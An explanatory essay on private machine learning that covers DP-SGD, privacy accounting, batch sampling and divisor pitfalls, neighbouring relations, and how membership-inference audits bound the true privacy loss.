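# Can private machine learning do better than DP-SGD? Teacher ensembles, convex losses and weaker adversaries

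## What does differential privacy promise, and how does DP-SGD keep the promise?

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the output of a computation can depend on any single record in its input. In machine learning, the computation is training, the output is a model, and the records may be medical files, emails or photographs. Ordinary training has no such limit, so the resulting model can reveal whether a particular record was in its training data. If the data came from a cancer clinic, this can reveal that a person has cancer. The usual way to train a neural network with differential privacy is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which caps the influence of each record on each training step and then adds random noise.

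A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a model was trained on a particular record. Its success depends heavily on how often the model saw the record. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated one stage of the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and inserted thousands of documents chosen by coin flip from matched pairs. They compared each document's likelihood under their model and under the official one, which had seen the same data apart from the insertions. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, their main test caught 3.8% of the documents that the model had seen once, and a refined version caught 8.8%. Catching most of the papers that were inserted repeatedly took between four and eight exposures.

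In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 smaller language models for comparison and found a similar pattern. They scored attacks by the chance that a random member of the training data ranks above a random non-member, so guessing would score 0.5. After one pass over the data, the score stayed below 0.7. For one small model, two passes over half the data raised it from 0.620 to 0.744.

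So the average document that a large model is trained on once is fairly hard to detect, but an unusual record may be easier to detect. *How to deploy machine learning with differential privacy?*, a guide on differentialprivacy.org, warns against the related mistake of assuming that a model must be private if it performs well on new data. A model can perform well on average without protecting outliers, and privacy has to hold for everyone. Also, when an attack fails, a later one may still succeed. Differential privacy addresses both problems because its guarantee covers every record and every attack.

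### The definition, and what it leaves an attacker

Call two datasets neighbours if one of them is the other plus a single record. Let M be a randomised algorithm, meaning one whose output depends partly on chance. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Either dataset can be D, so the limit applies in both directions. If ε and δ were both zero, the output would not depend on the data at all, and the model would be useless. Ignoring δ, one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 2.72 at ε = 1 and by at most 2,981 at ε = 8.

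The small allowance δ covers outcomes where the factor fails. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) recommends a δ far below 1/n for a dataset of n records because, in the worst case, an algorithm could expose each record with probability δ, or δn records on average, and still satisfy the definition.

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the output. A model may still learn that smokers have more heart disease, and an observer may apply that to Jane Smith, who smokes, whether or not her file was in the data. The strength of the guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. If it protects single examples and Jane contributed 20, her own protection is far weaker. Ponomareva and colleagues calculate that ε = 2 per example becomes ε = 40 for a person with 20 examples. Some papers define neighbouring datasets by replacing a record instead of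 adding or removing one. A replacement is a removal plus an addition, so the same ε is then roughly twice as strong a guarantee.

The definition turns into a limit on attackers in one line. Suppose an attacker looks at the model and says "member" for some set S of outputs. The false positive rate is the probability of landing in S when the record was absent, and the detection rate is the same probability when it was present. The definition relates exactly these two quantities, so

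detection rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ,

which *That which we call private* (2019) states as a proposition about any test of membership. Take ε = 1, δ near 0 and an attacker who tolerates 1% false positives. The detection rate is then at most 2.72 × 1%, or about 2.7%, against 1% for someone who guesses blindly. At ε = 2 the ceiling is 7.4% and at ε = 4 it is 55%.

At ε = 8 the same calculation gives 2,981%, which is above 100% and so sets no limit. Applying the definition to the outputs where the attacker says "not a member" shows that the attacker must miss at least a fraction e^(−ε) × (1 − δ − false positive rate) of the members. That comes to 0.033%, so the detection rate can be as high as 99.97%.

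A real training run at ε = 8 may be much safer than this, because a single (ε, δ) pair only summarises an algorithm's privacy. The trade-off function describes it fully. For each false positive rate, it gives the lowest rate of missed members that any attacker can achieve. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) made this function the basis of a more general definition of privacy. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) computed it for a DP-SGD run on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The result almost exactly matches the trade-off function for an attacker who sees one draw from a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and must say whether its centre is 0 or 1.57. At 1% false positives, such an attacker detects about 22% of members, which is still a real leak but far below 99.97%.

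These limits hold regardless of the attacker's knowledge or computing power, because the derivation does not depend on how the attacker chose S.

### Sensitivity, noise, composition and post-processing

To hide one record, an algorithm designer first has to know how much one record can matter. The sensitivity of a function f is the largest change that one record can cause in its value:

Δ = max ‖f(D) − f(D′)‖ over all neighbours D and D′,

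where ‖·‖ is ordinary length. A count of patients has sensitivity 1. A sum of incomes has infinite sensitivity, since the next person could earn any amount, unless the designer caps what each person may contribute.

The Gaussian mechanism releases f(D) plus random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σΔ. For ε below 1, Ponomareva and colleagues give the classical setting

σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

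For a patient count with ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this gives noise with a standard deviation of about 9.7. That much noise barely affects a count of 10,000 but makes a count of 12 nearly useless, which is why private statistics work better on large datasets.

Training uses the data thousands of times, and the privacy losses add up. Under basic composition, if the i-th release is (εᵢ, δᵢ)-private, all the releases together are (Σεᵢ, Σδᵢ)-private. If each release uses a separate part of the data, the largest εᵢ and δᵢ suffice, because each record is used only once. For deep learning, the bound from simple addition is too loose to be useful. *Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021) reports that it gives ε above 10,000 for accurate neural networks, while sharper accounting gives ε below 10 for the same runs.

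Post-processing, by contrast, does not weaken the guarantee. If M is (ε, δ)-private and g is any function that does not use the data D again, then g(M(D)) is also (ε, δ)-private. An attacker's analysis of a released model is such a function, so the guarantee holds however sophisticated the analysis is.

### One step of DP-SGD

A loss ℓ(θ; x) measures how badly a model with parameters θ fits an example x. Its gradient is the direction in θ in which the loss rises fastest. Stochastic gradient descent repeatedly takes a small random batch of examples and moves θ in the opposite direction. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) built on earlier private versions of this procedure and gave DP-SGD its standard form in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*. One step of DP-SGD works as follows.

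1. Pick a batch by including each of the N training examples independently with probability q.
2. For each example i in the batch, compute its own gradient gᵢ = ∇ℓ(θₜ; xᵢ).
3. Clip each gradient to length at most C by replacing gᵢ with ḡᵢ = gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C). With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4) has length 5 and shrinks to (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) stays as it is.
4. Sum the clipped gradients and add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σC to every coordinate. Call the result G.
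5. Update the parameters: θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηG/L, where η is the learning rate and L a fixed number close to the usual batch size.

An extra record adds at most one clipped gradient to the sum, so the sum has sensitivity C. Step 4 is therefore the Gaussian mechanism, and step 5 is post-processing. Composition then bounds the privacy loss over the whole run. Random sampling tightens this bound, because a record left out of a batch contributes nothing to that step.

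This argument assumes nothing about the loss. The gradient of an arbitrary neural network has no known upper limit on its length, so clipping imposes one. Many earlier private methods relied instead on convexity or smoothness, which deep learning may lack, as *Improving Deep Learning with Differential Privacy using Gradient Encoding and Denoising* (2020) notes. Abadi and colleagues rejected the seemingly simpler method of adding noise only once, to the finished model, because nobody has a tight description of how the final parameters depend on one record, and noise large enough for the worst case would make the model useless. Clipping must also act on each example's gradient. Engineers often clip only the batch average for stability, but a single extreme example can still swing that average from one direction to another.

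Dividing by L in step 5 doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee if L is a public constant. But many implementations divide by the actual batch size or by qN, both of which can change when one record joins. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* that the usual analysis ignores this change and that the true guarantee weakens as the number of parameters grows. They audited four implementations on small datasets and measured more leakage in each than the claimed guarantee allows.

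Clipping reduces accuracy because it biases the average gradient. Suppose nine examples have gradient −1 and a tenth has +20. The true average is +1.1, but clipping at C = 1 changes it to −0.8, so the model moves in the wrong direction. A larger C reduces the bias but increases the noise in proportion. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients.

The noise enters every coordinate. In a model with d parameters its length is about σC√d, so with a million parameters and σ = 1 it is about as long as the sum of a thousand clipped gradients that all point the same way. Training still works because the noise partly cancels over many steps, while the gradients' common direction adds up. Abadi and colleagues found, somewhat to their surprise, that a larger hidden layer did not lower accuracy. Bigger batches also help, since the same noise is added to a larger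 sum, and Ponomareva and colleagues argue that with enough data and computation a private model can often come close to a non-private one.

DP-SGD reduces accuracy more for some groups than for others. Patients with a rare condition supply few examples, and the noise hides patterns that only a few records support. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) lists amplified bias among the drawbacks of DP-SGD, along with the computing time that per-example gradients take and a strong dependence on settings such as C, σ and the learning rate.

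### What the proof lets the adversary have

Because the proof composes the steps one by one, it treats every noisy sum G as published, which would let anyone rebuild every intermediate model. In most deployments, the public sees only the final model. Nasr and colleagues explain that researchers made this assumption because step-by-step composition was the only way they knew to analyze deep networks, not because it was realistic. It is sometimes realistic, as in federated learning, where phones train a shared model together and participants' devices receive partly trained models.

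The proof also assumes that the adversary may know every record except the one in question, or may even have written the others, which Abadi and colleagues consider a real possibility when data is crowdsourced. The adversary has unlimited computing power and may choose gradients directly, although an outsider can usually supply only examples. The guarantee must hold for every dataset, however contrived. These assumptions make the guarantee robust, but they may also require more noise than a realistic threat would.

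### Convex, strongly convex and smooth losses

Some private methods make better use of the same noise by making assumptions about the shape of the loss. For a model with a single parameter w, the loss f(w) can be drawn as a curve.

The curve is convex if the straight line between any two of its points never runs below it:

f(λu + (1 − λ)v) ≤ λf(u) + (1 − λ)f(v) for all u, v and every λ between 0 and 1.

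Curves shaped like a bowl, a V or a straight slope are all convex. On a convex curve, any point with no lower point nearby is as low as the curve gets.

A strongly convex curve bends upward by at least a minimum amount everywhere, meaning that for some m > 0 it stays convex after we subtract the parabola (m/2)w². The bowl f(w) = w² is strongly convex, but the straight slope and the V are not, because the slope and the arms of the V do not bend.

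Smoothness limits how much a loss can bend. Its slope may change by at most β|u − v| between u and v, for some fixed β. The V is not smooth, because its slope jumps at the tip. The bowl is both smooth and strongly convex. Logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, has a convex loss, and adding a penalty proportional to the squared length of θ makes it strongly convex.

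Neural network losses are generally non-convex. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by w twice and is trained to return 1 for the input 1. Its squared loss is (w² − 1)², which is 0 at w = −1 and w = 1 but rises to 1 at w = 0. The loss therefore goes above the straight line joining its two minima, which a convex function never does.

The shape of the loss matters for privacy because it determines how a small difference between two models changes during training. Suppose two copies of a model differ slightly because only one was trained on Jane Smith's record. If both then take gradient steps on the same smooth convex loss, with a small enough learning rate, they never move further apart. If the loss is also strongly convex, they move closer together, and the effect of her record fades. On the two-valley curve, copies that start on either side of the hump end up in different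 valleys, so a tiny difference becomes a large one.

### Four ways to improve the bargain

There are four ways one might train a more accurate model than DP-SGD does for the same protection, or get more protection at the same accuracy. First, DP-SGD may already protect data better than its ε suggests, in which case a tighter proof would allow less noise without changing the training or the adversary. Second, one can assume that the loss is convex, so that the effects of old disturbances fade and releasing only the final model reveals less. Third, one can assume a weaker adversary, who never sees the intermediate models or cannot choose the data, even when the loss is not convex. Fourth, one can use a different algorithm. The best-known candidate is PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), in which models trained on separate parts of the private data take a noisy vote on the labels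 used to train a public model.

A smaller ε from any of these is an improvement only if the guarantees being compared protect the same kind of record under the same neighbouring relation and against the same adversary. If only one method uses public data, part of its gain may come from that data rather than from the method.

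## How is the privacy loss of a DP-SGD run added up?

A privacy accountant is a program that takes the settings of a DP-SGD run (mainly the noise multiplier σ, the sampling probability q, the number of steps and δ) and returns an upper bound on ε. Two accountants can return very different bounds for the same run because they keep different amounts of information about each step. With a tighter bound, the developer can report a smaller ε for the same training run, or keep the old ε and add less noise.

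All accountants start from the same quantity. Let P be the distribution of the outputs when Jane Smith's record is in the data, and Q the distribution when it is not. The privacy loss of an output o is

L(o) = ln(P(o) / Q(o)).

An output that is twice as likely with her record as without it has a privacy loss of ln 2, or 0.69. An output that is more likely without her record has a negative loss. Every step of DP-SGD draws fresh noise, so the probability of a whole sequence of outputs is a product with one factor per step, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The loss of the run is therefore the sum of the losses of its steps, and accounting comes down to bounding how large this random sum can get. Feldman and Shenfeld (2026), in *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT*, give the exact link to the definition, which amounts to

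δ(ε) = E[max(0, 1 − e^(ε − L))],

where E is the average over outputs drawn from P. A second calculation with P and Q swapped covers the other direction, and the larger δ counts.

### Adding up 100 steps

An example run takes 100 steps of DP-SGD on the full dataset (q = 1) with σ = 10, clipping threshold C = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. In the worst case, Jane's clipped gradient has length 1 and points the same way at every step. An adversary who knows all the other records can subtract their gradients. This leaves one draw o per step, along Jane's direction, from a bell curve with standard deviation 10. The curve is centred on 1 if her record is in the data and on 0 if it is not. By definition, the privacy loss of each step is then L = (2o − 1)/200. When her record is present, this loss follows a bell curve with mean 0.005 and standard deviation 0.1.

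Basic composition adds up an upper bound on the privacy loss of each step. With δ = 10⁻⁷ per step, the classical formula for the Gaussian mechanism gives a bound of √(2 ln(1.25/10⁻⁷))/10 = 0.57, so 100 steps come to ε = 57, which is practically no protection. The total is so large because every step is counted at its maximum, even though about 48% of the steps have a negative loss, which cancels part of the loss from the others.

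Advanced composition, which Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan published in 2010, takes this cancellation into account. The sum of k fluctuating terms usually strays from its average by an amount proportional to √k. In a sharper form that Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath proved in 2015, k steps that are each (ε₀, δ₀)-private have a combined

ε = ε₀ √(2k ln(1/δ′)) + k ε₀ (e^ε₀ − 1)/(e^ε₀ + 1)

and a combined δ of kδ₀ + δ′. The first term covers the fluctuation and the second the average loss. If half of the total δ goes to the steps and half to δ′, then ε₀ is 0.58 and ε is 28.8 + 16.6, or about 45. This is still far too high. The formula knows nothing about a step except its ceiling, so it has to allow for an average loss of 0.166 per step, when the real average is 0.005.

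Abadi and colleagues removed most of this slack in 2016 with the moments accountant, which describes the whole distribution of the loss. For a positive number λ, it computes ln E[e^(λL)] for each step, where L is the privacy loss of that step, and adds the results to get a sum S. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the total loss exceeds ε is at most e^(S − λε). This holds for every positive λ, so the accountant tries many values and keeps the smallest bound.

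Rényi differential privacy (RDP), which Ilya Mironov defined in 2017, turned the same bookkeeping into a privacy definition of its own, so that any algorithm with a known Rényi divergence can enter the sum. The Rényi divergence of order α is

D_α = ln E[e^((α − 1)L)] / (α − 1),

which is the moments accountant's quantity with λ = α − 1, divided by α − 1. For the example, the calculation takes four lines.

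1. One Gaussian step has divergence α/(2σ²) = α/200.
2. One hundred steps have divergence 100 × α/200 = α/2.
3. The simple conversion to ordinary differential privacy is ε = α/2 + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1), where ln(1/δ) = 11.51.
4. The best order is α = 1 + √(2 × 11.51) = 5.80, which gives ε = 2.90 + 2.40 = 5.30.

For full-batch training one can skip the bound and compute ε exactly. The total loss depends only on the sum of the 100 draws. That sum has a standard deviation of 10 × √100 = 100, and its centre is 100 with Jane's record and 0 without it. Dividing by 100 leaves a single draw with standard deviation 1, centred on 1 or 0. The whole run is therefore exactly as private as one Gaussian release with noise multiplier 1. Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable DP-SGD*, state the general rule, which replaces σ by σ′ = σ/√E for E uses of each record, together with an exact formula that Balle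 and Wang derived in 2018:

δ(ε) = Φ(−σ′ε + 1/(2σ′)) − e^ε Φ(−σ′ε − 1/(2σ′)).

Φ(x) is the probability that a value drawn from a standard normal distribution is below x. With σ′ = 1 and ε = 4.377, the first term is Φ(−3.877) = 5.29 × 10⁻⁵. The second term is 79.6 × Φ(−4.877) = 4.29 × 10⁻⁵. The difference is 10⁻⁵, as required, so the true ε is about 4.4.

The gap between 5.3 and 4.4 comes entirely from the conversion. Part of it arises because Markov's inequality overestimates how often the loss is large. The total loss has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, so it exceeds 4.76 with probability 10⁻⁵, and using this exact probability would lower ε from 5.30 to 4.76. The rest of the gap arises because the simple conversion treats every loss above ε as a complete failure, while the definition of differential privacy counts only the excess. With the exact formula, a developer who needed ε = 5.3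 could reduce the noise σ by 15%, from 10 to about 8.5.

Once training uses random batches, no such closed formula exists. Numerical accountants instead tabulate the distribution of the loss for one step, the privacy loss distribution (PLD), on a fine grid. They then combine one copy of the table per step, usually with the fast Fourier transform, and compute δ from the result. Feldman and Shenfeld credit the idea to Meiser and Mohammadi's 2018 work and call it the standard approach for DP-SGD today. The remaining overestimate of ε comes from rounding, because an accountant that always rounds losses up inflates their average. In one communication-saving variant of DP-SGD, Feldman and Shenfeld's accountant, which rounds without changing the mean of the likelihood ratio, lowered ε from 0.985 to 0.92 at the same noise. Audits have also measured leakage close to the computed ε when the adversary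 sees every step, so better arithmetic alone can lower ε only a little further.

### Why a random batch leaks less

Suppose that Jane's record enters a batch with probability q, independently of all other records, and that a certain output would have privacy loss L if she were certain to be in it. She is absent with probability 1 − q, and then the output is equally likely with or without her in the dataset. The likelihood ratio is therefore a mixture of 1 and e^L, and the loss shrinks to

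ln(1 + q(e^L − 1)).

For q = 0.01 and L = 1, this is 0.017, nearly 60 times smaller than L. For L = 10, it is 5.4, a reduction of less than half. Sampling therefore helps most when each step is already fairly private, and much less when the noise is small.

The gain depends on keeping the batch secret. If the adversary learns that Jane was in a particular batch, the output for that step is no longer a mixture and the loss is L again. So the amplified ε does not hold if an outsider can read a log of which records went into which batch, or can guess the random seed.

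*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how much random sampling can lower ε. The run has σ = 0.5, δ = 10⁻⁶ and 10,000 steps with q = 1/10,000, so each record enters one batch on average. If the batches followed a fixed, known order, ε would be 10.997. With secret random batches, Google's open-source accounting library gives an ε below 3.43 by RDP and below 1.96 by PLD.

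Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, prove that one pass over shuffled data in M steps needs a noise multiplier of at least 1/√(2 ln M), or the worst-case adversary gains a large advantage. At M = 10,000 the threshold is 0.23. Below it, some test has false positive and miss rates that sum to at most 0.55, compared with 1 for guessing. The threshold falls so slowly as M grows that splitting the data into more batches barely helps. They also show that the same limit holds for independent sampling, up to a constant factor.

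### Poisson sampling in the proof, shuffling in the code

The calculation for Jane assumed Poisson sampling, in which every record has its own independent chance of entering each batch. Most training software instead shuffles the dataset and cuts it into batches of equal size. In the original DP-SGD paper, Abadi and colleagues wrote that they shuffled for efficiency but assumed independent sampling to make the analysis easier. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) finds that state-of-the-art implementations still often shuffle but report guarantees as though they had used Poisson sampling.

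There are practical reasons for this. Poisson sampling needs random access to the data, which is slow when the dataset does not fit in memory. Its batches also vary in size, which can force software to recompile and does not work at all on Google's TPU chips. Opacus, Meta's library for private training, is unusual in supporting Poisson sampling.

For the run with σ = 0.5, Chua and colleagues proved that shuffling has an ε above 10.994. Anyone who shuffled the data and reported 1.96 would understate ε by a factor of more than five, and shuffling would give almost no more privacy than a fixed, known order. At σ = 1.3, the reported ε would be below 0.031 and the true ε above 0.26. The gap in δ can be even larger. With σ = 0.4 and ε fixed at 4, Poisson sampling has a δ below 1.18 × 10⁻⁵, while shuffling has a δ of at least 0.226.

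The reason is that the adversary can use the other records to work out which batch Jane is in. Suppose that her gradient is +1, everyone else's is −1, and every batch holds b records. A batch without her sums to −b. The batch with her sums to −b + 2, or to −b + 1 if her record is blank. Either way, the adversary can identify her batch by its sum, so the sampling no longer hides anything. Under Poisson sampling, knowing which other records are in a batch doesn't help the adversary tell whether hers is.

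This comparison uses the same neighbouring relation for both sampling methods. Removing a record would change the number left to divide into equal batches, so Chua and colleagues instead replace it with a blank that contributes a zero gradient. For Poisson sampling, this gives the same ε as removal. The true guarantee under shuffling is this weak, but the dataset in their proof is contrived, so not every real model leaks this much. Chua and colleagues also prove that at large enough ε, Poisson sampling is less private than a fixed order, because it can by chance draw the same record many times, while a fixed order uses each record exactly once.

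One fix is to make the code use the Poisson sampling that the proof assumes. In *Scalable DP-SGD*, Chua and colleagues generated Poisson batches in parallel across many machines. They made the batches the same size by padding small ones with zero-weight examples and truncating large ones. The truncation adds a tiny amount to δ. They tested this on about 46 million online advertising records. Poisson sampling and shuffling gave similar accuracy at the same σ. But shuffling needs more noise when its privacy loss is counted correctly, so it was less accurate at small ε, even at the lowest noise level their bounds allowed. It was slightly more accurate at large ε. For repeated passes over the data, they found substantial gaps between the privacy guarantees of the two methods, whether or not the order was reshuffled each time.

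Another repair is to change the sampler. In *Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) put each record into one randomly chosen batch, independently of the others. Every record is still used once per pass, as in shuffling, but the positions of the other records no longer reveal Jane's. They proved that this is always at least as private as shuffling. In their experiments, it matched shuffling's accuracy at the same noise, with an ε similar to or lower than Poisson sampling's.

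It is less clear how the new sampler compares with Poisson sampling across all settings. *Near Exact Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* (2024) found that the two reduced the error of DP-SGD by similar amounts at small ε, but that Poisson sampling did substantially better at larger ε. A more general scheme, random allocation, places each record in k randomly chosen steps out of t. Feldman and Shenfeld report that, under the most accurate analysis, it is slightly more private than Poisson sampling in nearly all regimes at the same noise and expected batch size. *Privacy Amplification Without Independence* (2026) calls random allocation the leading candidate to replace Poisson sampling, and notes that nobody has yet found a tight privacy analysis of ordinary shuffling.

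### When the divisor depends on the data

Even with the right sampler, the division that ends each step can break the guarantee. Wang and colleagues showed this for division by the actual batch size and by the expected batch size, qN.

The leak comes through the scale of the noise. In a full-batch run that divides by the number of records, N, adding Jane's record changes the divisor to N + 1 and so shrinks the noise in every coordinate by a factor of N/(N + 1). This change is too small to detect in one coordinate, but an adversary who knows the other gradients can pool all d coordinates and estimate the noise level to within a relative error of about 1/√(2d). For one of the models that Wang and colleagues examined, which has about 1.5 million parameters, this error is 0.06%, smaller than the 0.1% change in noise when a dataset grows from 1,000 records to 1,001. The accountant's ε does not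 include this leak, because it does not depend on the number of parameters.

In some cases, the claimed guarantee implies that an adversary who misses half of the members has a false positive rate above 40%, while the corrected analysis allows a rate below 20%. Wang and colleagues proved that full-batch training violates the claimed guarantee once the model has enough parameters. Their audits also found violations with sampled batches, but only for single steps on datasets of a few records with high noise, a setting they chose to make the discrepancy visible. On MNIST's 60,000 images of handwritten digits, the guarantee they could prove was noticeably weaker than claimed for division by qN, but close to the claim for division by the actual batch size. These results show that the old proof does not apply to large datasets with sampled batches, but they do not show how much actually leaks.

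Opacus has used all the variants, dividing by the actual batch size in version 0.13, by qN in version 0.15, and by qN rounded down in version 1.5.4. Rounding makes the problem rarer, because adding a record changes the divisor only when qN reaches the next whole number. With q = 0.005, that happens once every 200 records, for example when a dataset grows from 140,199 records to 140,200. For those two sizes, Wang and colleagues calculated that 200 steps can have a weaker guarantee than Opacus reports.

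Dividing by a fixed public number solves this problem without reducing accuracy. Dividing by qN is also safe if the guarantee treats N as public, as it does when neighbouring datasets differ by replacing one record.

### What add/remove neighbours leave unprotected

Most accountants, including the one in Opacus, compute ε for adding or removing a record. This ε limits what an adversary can learn about whether Jane was in the data. But often the adversary already knows that she was. For example, everyone may know that a hospital trained its model on all of its patients, and the adversary wants to learn Jane's diagnosis. The relevant comparison is then between two datasets that differ only in the contents of Jane's record.

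In the 100-step example, removing Jane's record moves the centre of the adversary's single draw from 1 to 0. Replacing it can reverse her gradient and move the centre from 1 to −1. This doubles the distance, which has the same effect as reducing the noise multiplier from 1 to 0.5, and the exact formula gives ε = 10.0 instead of 4.4. The common rule that replacement doubles ε also lets δ grow by a factor of 1 + e^ε, about 80 here. Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Membership* that ε can more than double when δ is held fixed.

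They also tested whether real training leaks this much by fine-tuning the last layer of an image model on 500 pictures from CIFAR-10. They trained 2,500 copies per audit, half with a chosen record and half with a substitute. The adversary saw no intermediate models. In the strongest attack, the two canaries were gradients of the maximum length in opposite directions, placed on the parameter that otherwise changed least. The measured leakage exceeded the ε for adding or removing a record and closely followed the ε for replacement.

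Weaker attacks, which could only plant an ordinary or mislabelled example in the data, also measured a privacy loss above the add/remove ε when models were fine-tuned with large sampling rates. For a network trained from scratch on shopping records, the loss measured by these attacks stayed below the add/remove ε, and only the attacks that planted gradients came close to the replacement ε.

The add/remove guarantee is correct for adding or removing a record, so the software is not in error. But a developer who wants to protect labels or diagnoses needs an accountant for replacing a record. Pradhan and colleagues adapted Microsoft's numerical accountant to do this, and their version gives a much tighter bound than doubling the usual ε.

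The true ε of a run can be well above the reported one because of details that are rarely reported with it. In the run with σ = 0.5, replacing RDP with numerical accounting lowered the bound from 3.43 to 1.96, but shuffling the data would raise the true value to about 11. A fair comparison with another method therefore also depends on how each method formed its batches and what it divided by.

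## Could a better proof lower ε without new assumptions?

In the 100-step example, better accounting lowered ε from 57 to 4.4 without changing the training. How much further accounting can lower it depends on the gap between the reported ε and the true one, which is the smallest ε for which the guarantee holds. Accounting gives an upper bound on the true ε. A privacy audit gives a lower bound by attacking the training method and showing that the guarantee fails for any ε below that bound. If the two bounds meet, no better proof exists for that adversary, because a known attack already succeeds as much as the guarantee allows.

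### How an audit turns errors into ε

An auditor trains many models on some dataset, and many more on the same dataset plus one planted record, the canary. An attack examines each model and guesses whether its training data included the canary. The wrong guesses give the attack's false positive rate and its miss rate. Every (ε, δ)-private algorithm keeps the detection rate at or below e^ε × false positive rate + δ, so the auditor can solve for ε:

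ε ≥ ln((detection rate − δ) / false positive rate).

Swapping the two datasets gives a second bound, ε ≥ ln((1 − δ − false positive rate) / miss rate), and the auditor reports the larger bound.

In one audit, Nasr and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 models that DP-SGD had trained with ε = 4. The attack detected 1.7% of members at a false positive rate of 0.2%. Using these rates directly gives a lower bound on ε of ln(1.7/0.2), or about 2.1. But the 0.2% comes from two mistakes in 1,000 trials, and an attack with a higher true error rate could easily have made so few by luck. At 95% confidence, the false positive rate could be as high as 0.72% and the detection rate as low as 0.99%, which reduces the bound to about 0.3 (Nasr and colleagues report 0.31). With only 1,000 trials, even an attack that made no mistakes could give a lower bound of at most 5.60.

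### A ladder of adversaries

The first audits of DP-SGD left a large gap between the privacy loss that the proofs allowed and the loss that attacks could demonstrate. Jayaraman and Evans, in *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice* (2019), conjectured that the proofs greatly overestimate what attackers can learn. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) strengthened the attack by planting a poisoned example, but their adversary saw only the model's predictions, and a gap remained. Some researchers found the gap reassuring and argued that even a language model with ε = 100,000 might be safe in practice. The gap could mean either that DP-SGD was much more private than anyone could prove or that the attacks were weak.

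To find out which, Nasr and colleagues built six adversaries in 2021, each with more of the powers that the proof allows.

| Adversary | What it sees | What it controls | Measured ε | Theoretical ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API access | Predictions of the final model | Nothing; the extra record is an ordinary one | 0.31 | 4 |
| Static poisoning | Predictions of the final model | One crafted example | Within about a factor of 10 | 1 to 10 |
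| Intermediate models | Every model during training | One crafted example | 0.25 | 2 |
| Adaptive poisoning | Every model during training | A newly crafted example at each step | 0.37 | 2 |
| Gradient attack | Every model during training | The canary's gradient itself | 0.3 | 1 |
| Malicious dataset | Every model during training | The gradient and all the other records | 3.6 | 4 |

The rows come from different datasets and values of ε, so only the rough ratios of lower bound to upper bound are comparable. These rise from less than a tenth for API access to nine tenths for the malicious dataset.

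Surprisingly, an adversary who averaged the canary's loss over all the intermediate models, or took the maximum, did only slightly better than one who saw just the final model. Access to the intermediate models became useful when the adversary could also craft a new example at each step to suit the current model.

In the gradient attack, the adversary inserts a gradient directly instead of a training example. It picks the parameters that training changes least and inserts a gradient of the maximum length that pushes half of them up and half down. It then looks for this pattern in the model's weights. When the proven ε was 1, the attack measured 0.3. Nasr and colleagues call this almost tight, which seems generous, and they report that the gap widened at larger ε.

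The random movement caused by the other records' gradients still protected the canary. The last adversary removes this movement by giving every other record the label that the untrained model already predicts, so that their gradients are close to zero. It also sets the learning rate to zero so that the model keeps predicting those labels. The guarantee covers every dataset and every learning rate, including these, although nobody would train a model this way. With only the canary and the noise left, the audit reached 3.6 out of 4.

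Nasr and colleagues concluded that the "era of 'free privacy'" from better analysis was over under the existing assumptions. To get a smaller ε, researchers would have to change the algorithm or restrict the adversary. The 100-step example supports this mathematically, independently of the experiments. Its value of 4.4 is exact, so some test achieves it and no proof can go below it.

### The same result on ordinary data

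It remained unclear whether the analysis is tight only for contrived datasets. On CIFAR-10, the 2021 audit measured an ε below 1, compared with a theoretical value of 8, even with planted gradients. Ordinary data might therefore provide extra protection that a better proof could account for.

But the low number could also have come from the statistics. In the 100-step example, the test that reveals the full ε of 4.4 flags about one member in 19,000 and one non-member in 1.9 million. An auditor who relied on counting errors would need millions of training runs to see both kinds of flag.

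Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, avoided this by using what they knew about the noise. If the attack's scores follow one of two bell curves of equal width, a single pair of error rates determines how far apart the centres are, in standard deviations:

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − false positive rate) − Φ⁻¹(miss rate),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Suppose that the attacker in the 100-step example, who sees a single draw centred on 0 or 1, says "member" whenever it exceeds 0.5. Both error rates are then 30.9%. The direct conversion gives ε ≥ ln(69.1/30.9), or only 0.81. The new formula gives μ = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which corresponds to the full ε of 4.4. The attack is the same in both cases. In a test on worst-case data, 1,000 observations were enough for a tight estimate by this route, while the direct method needed 100 million.

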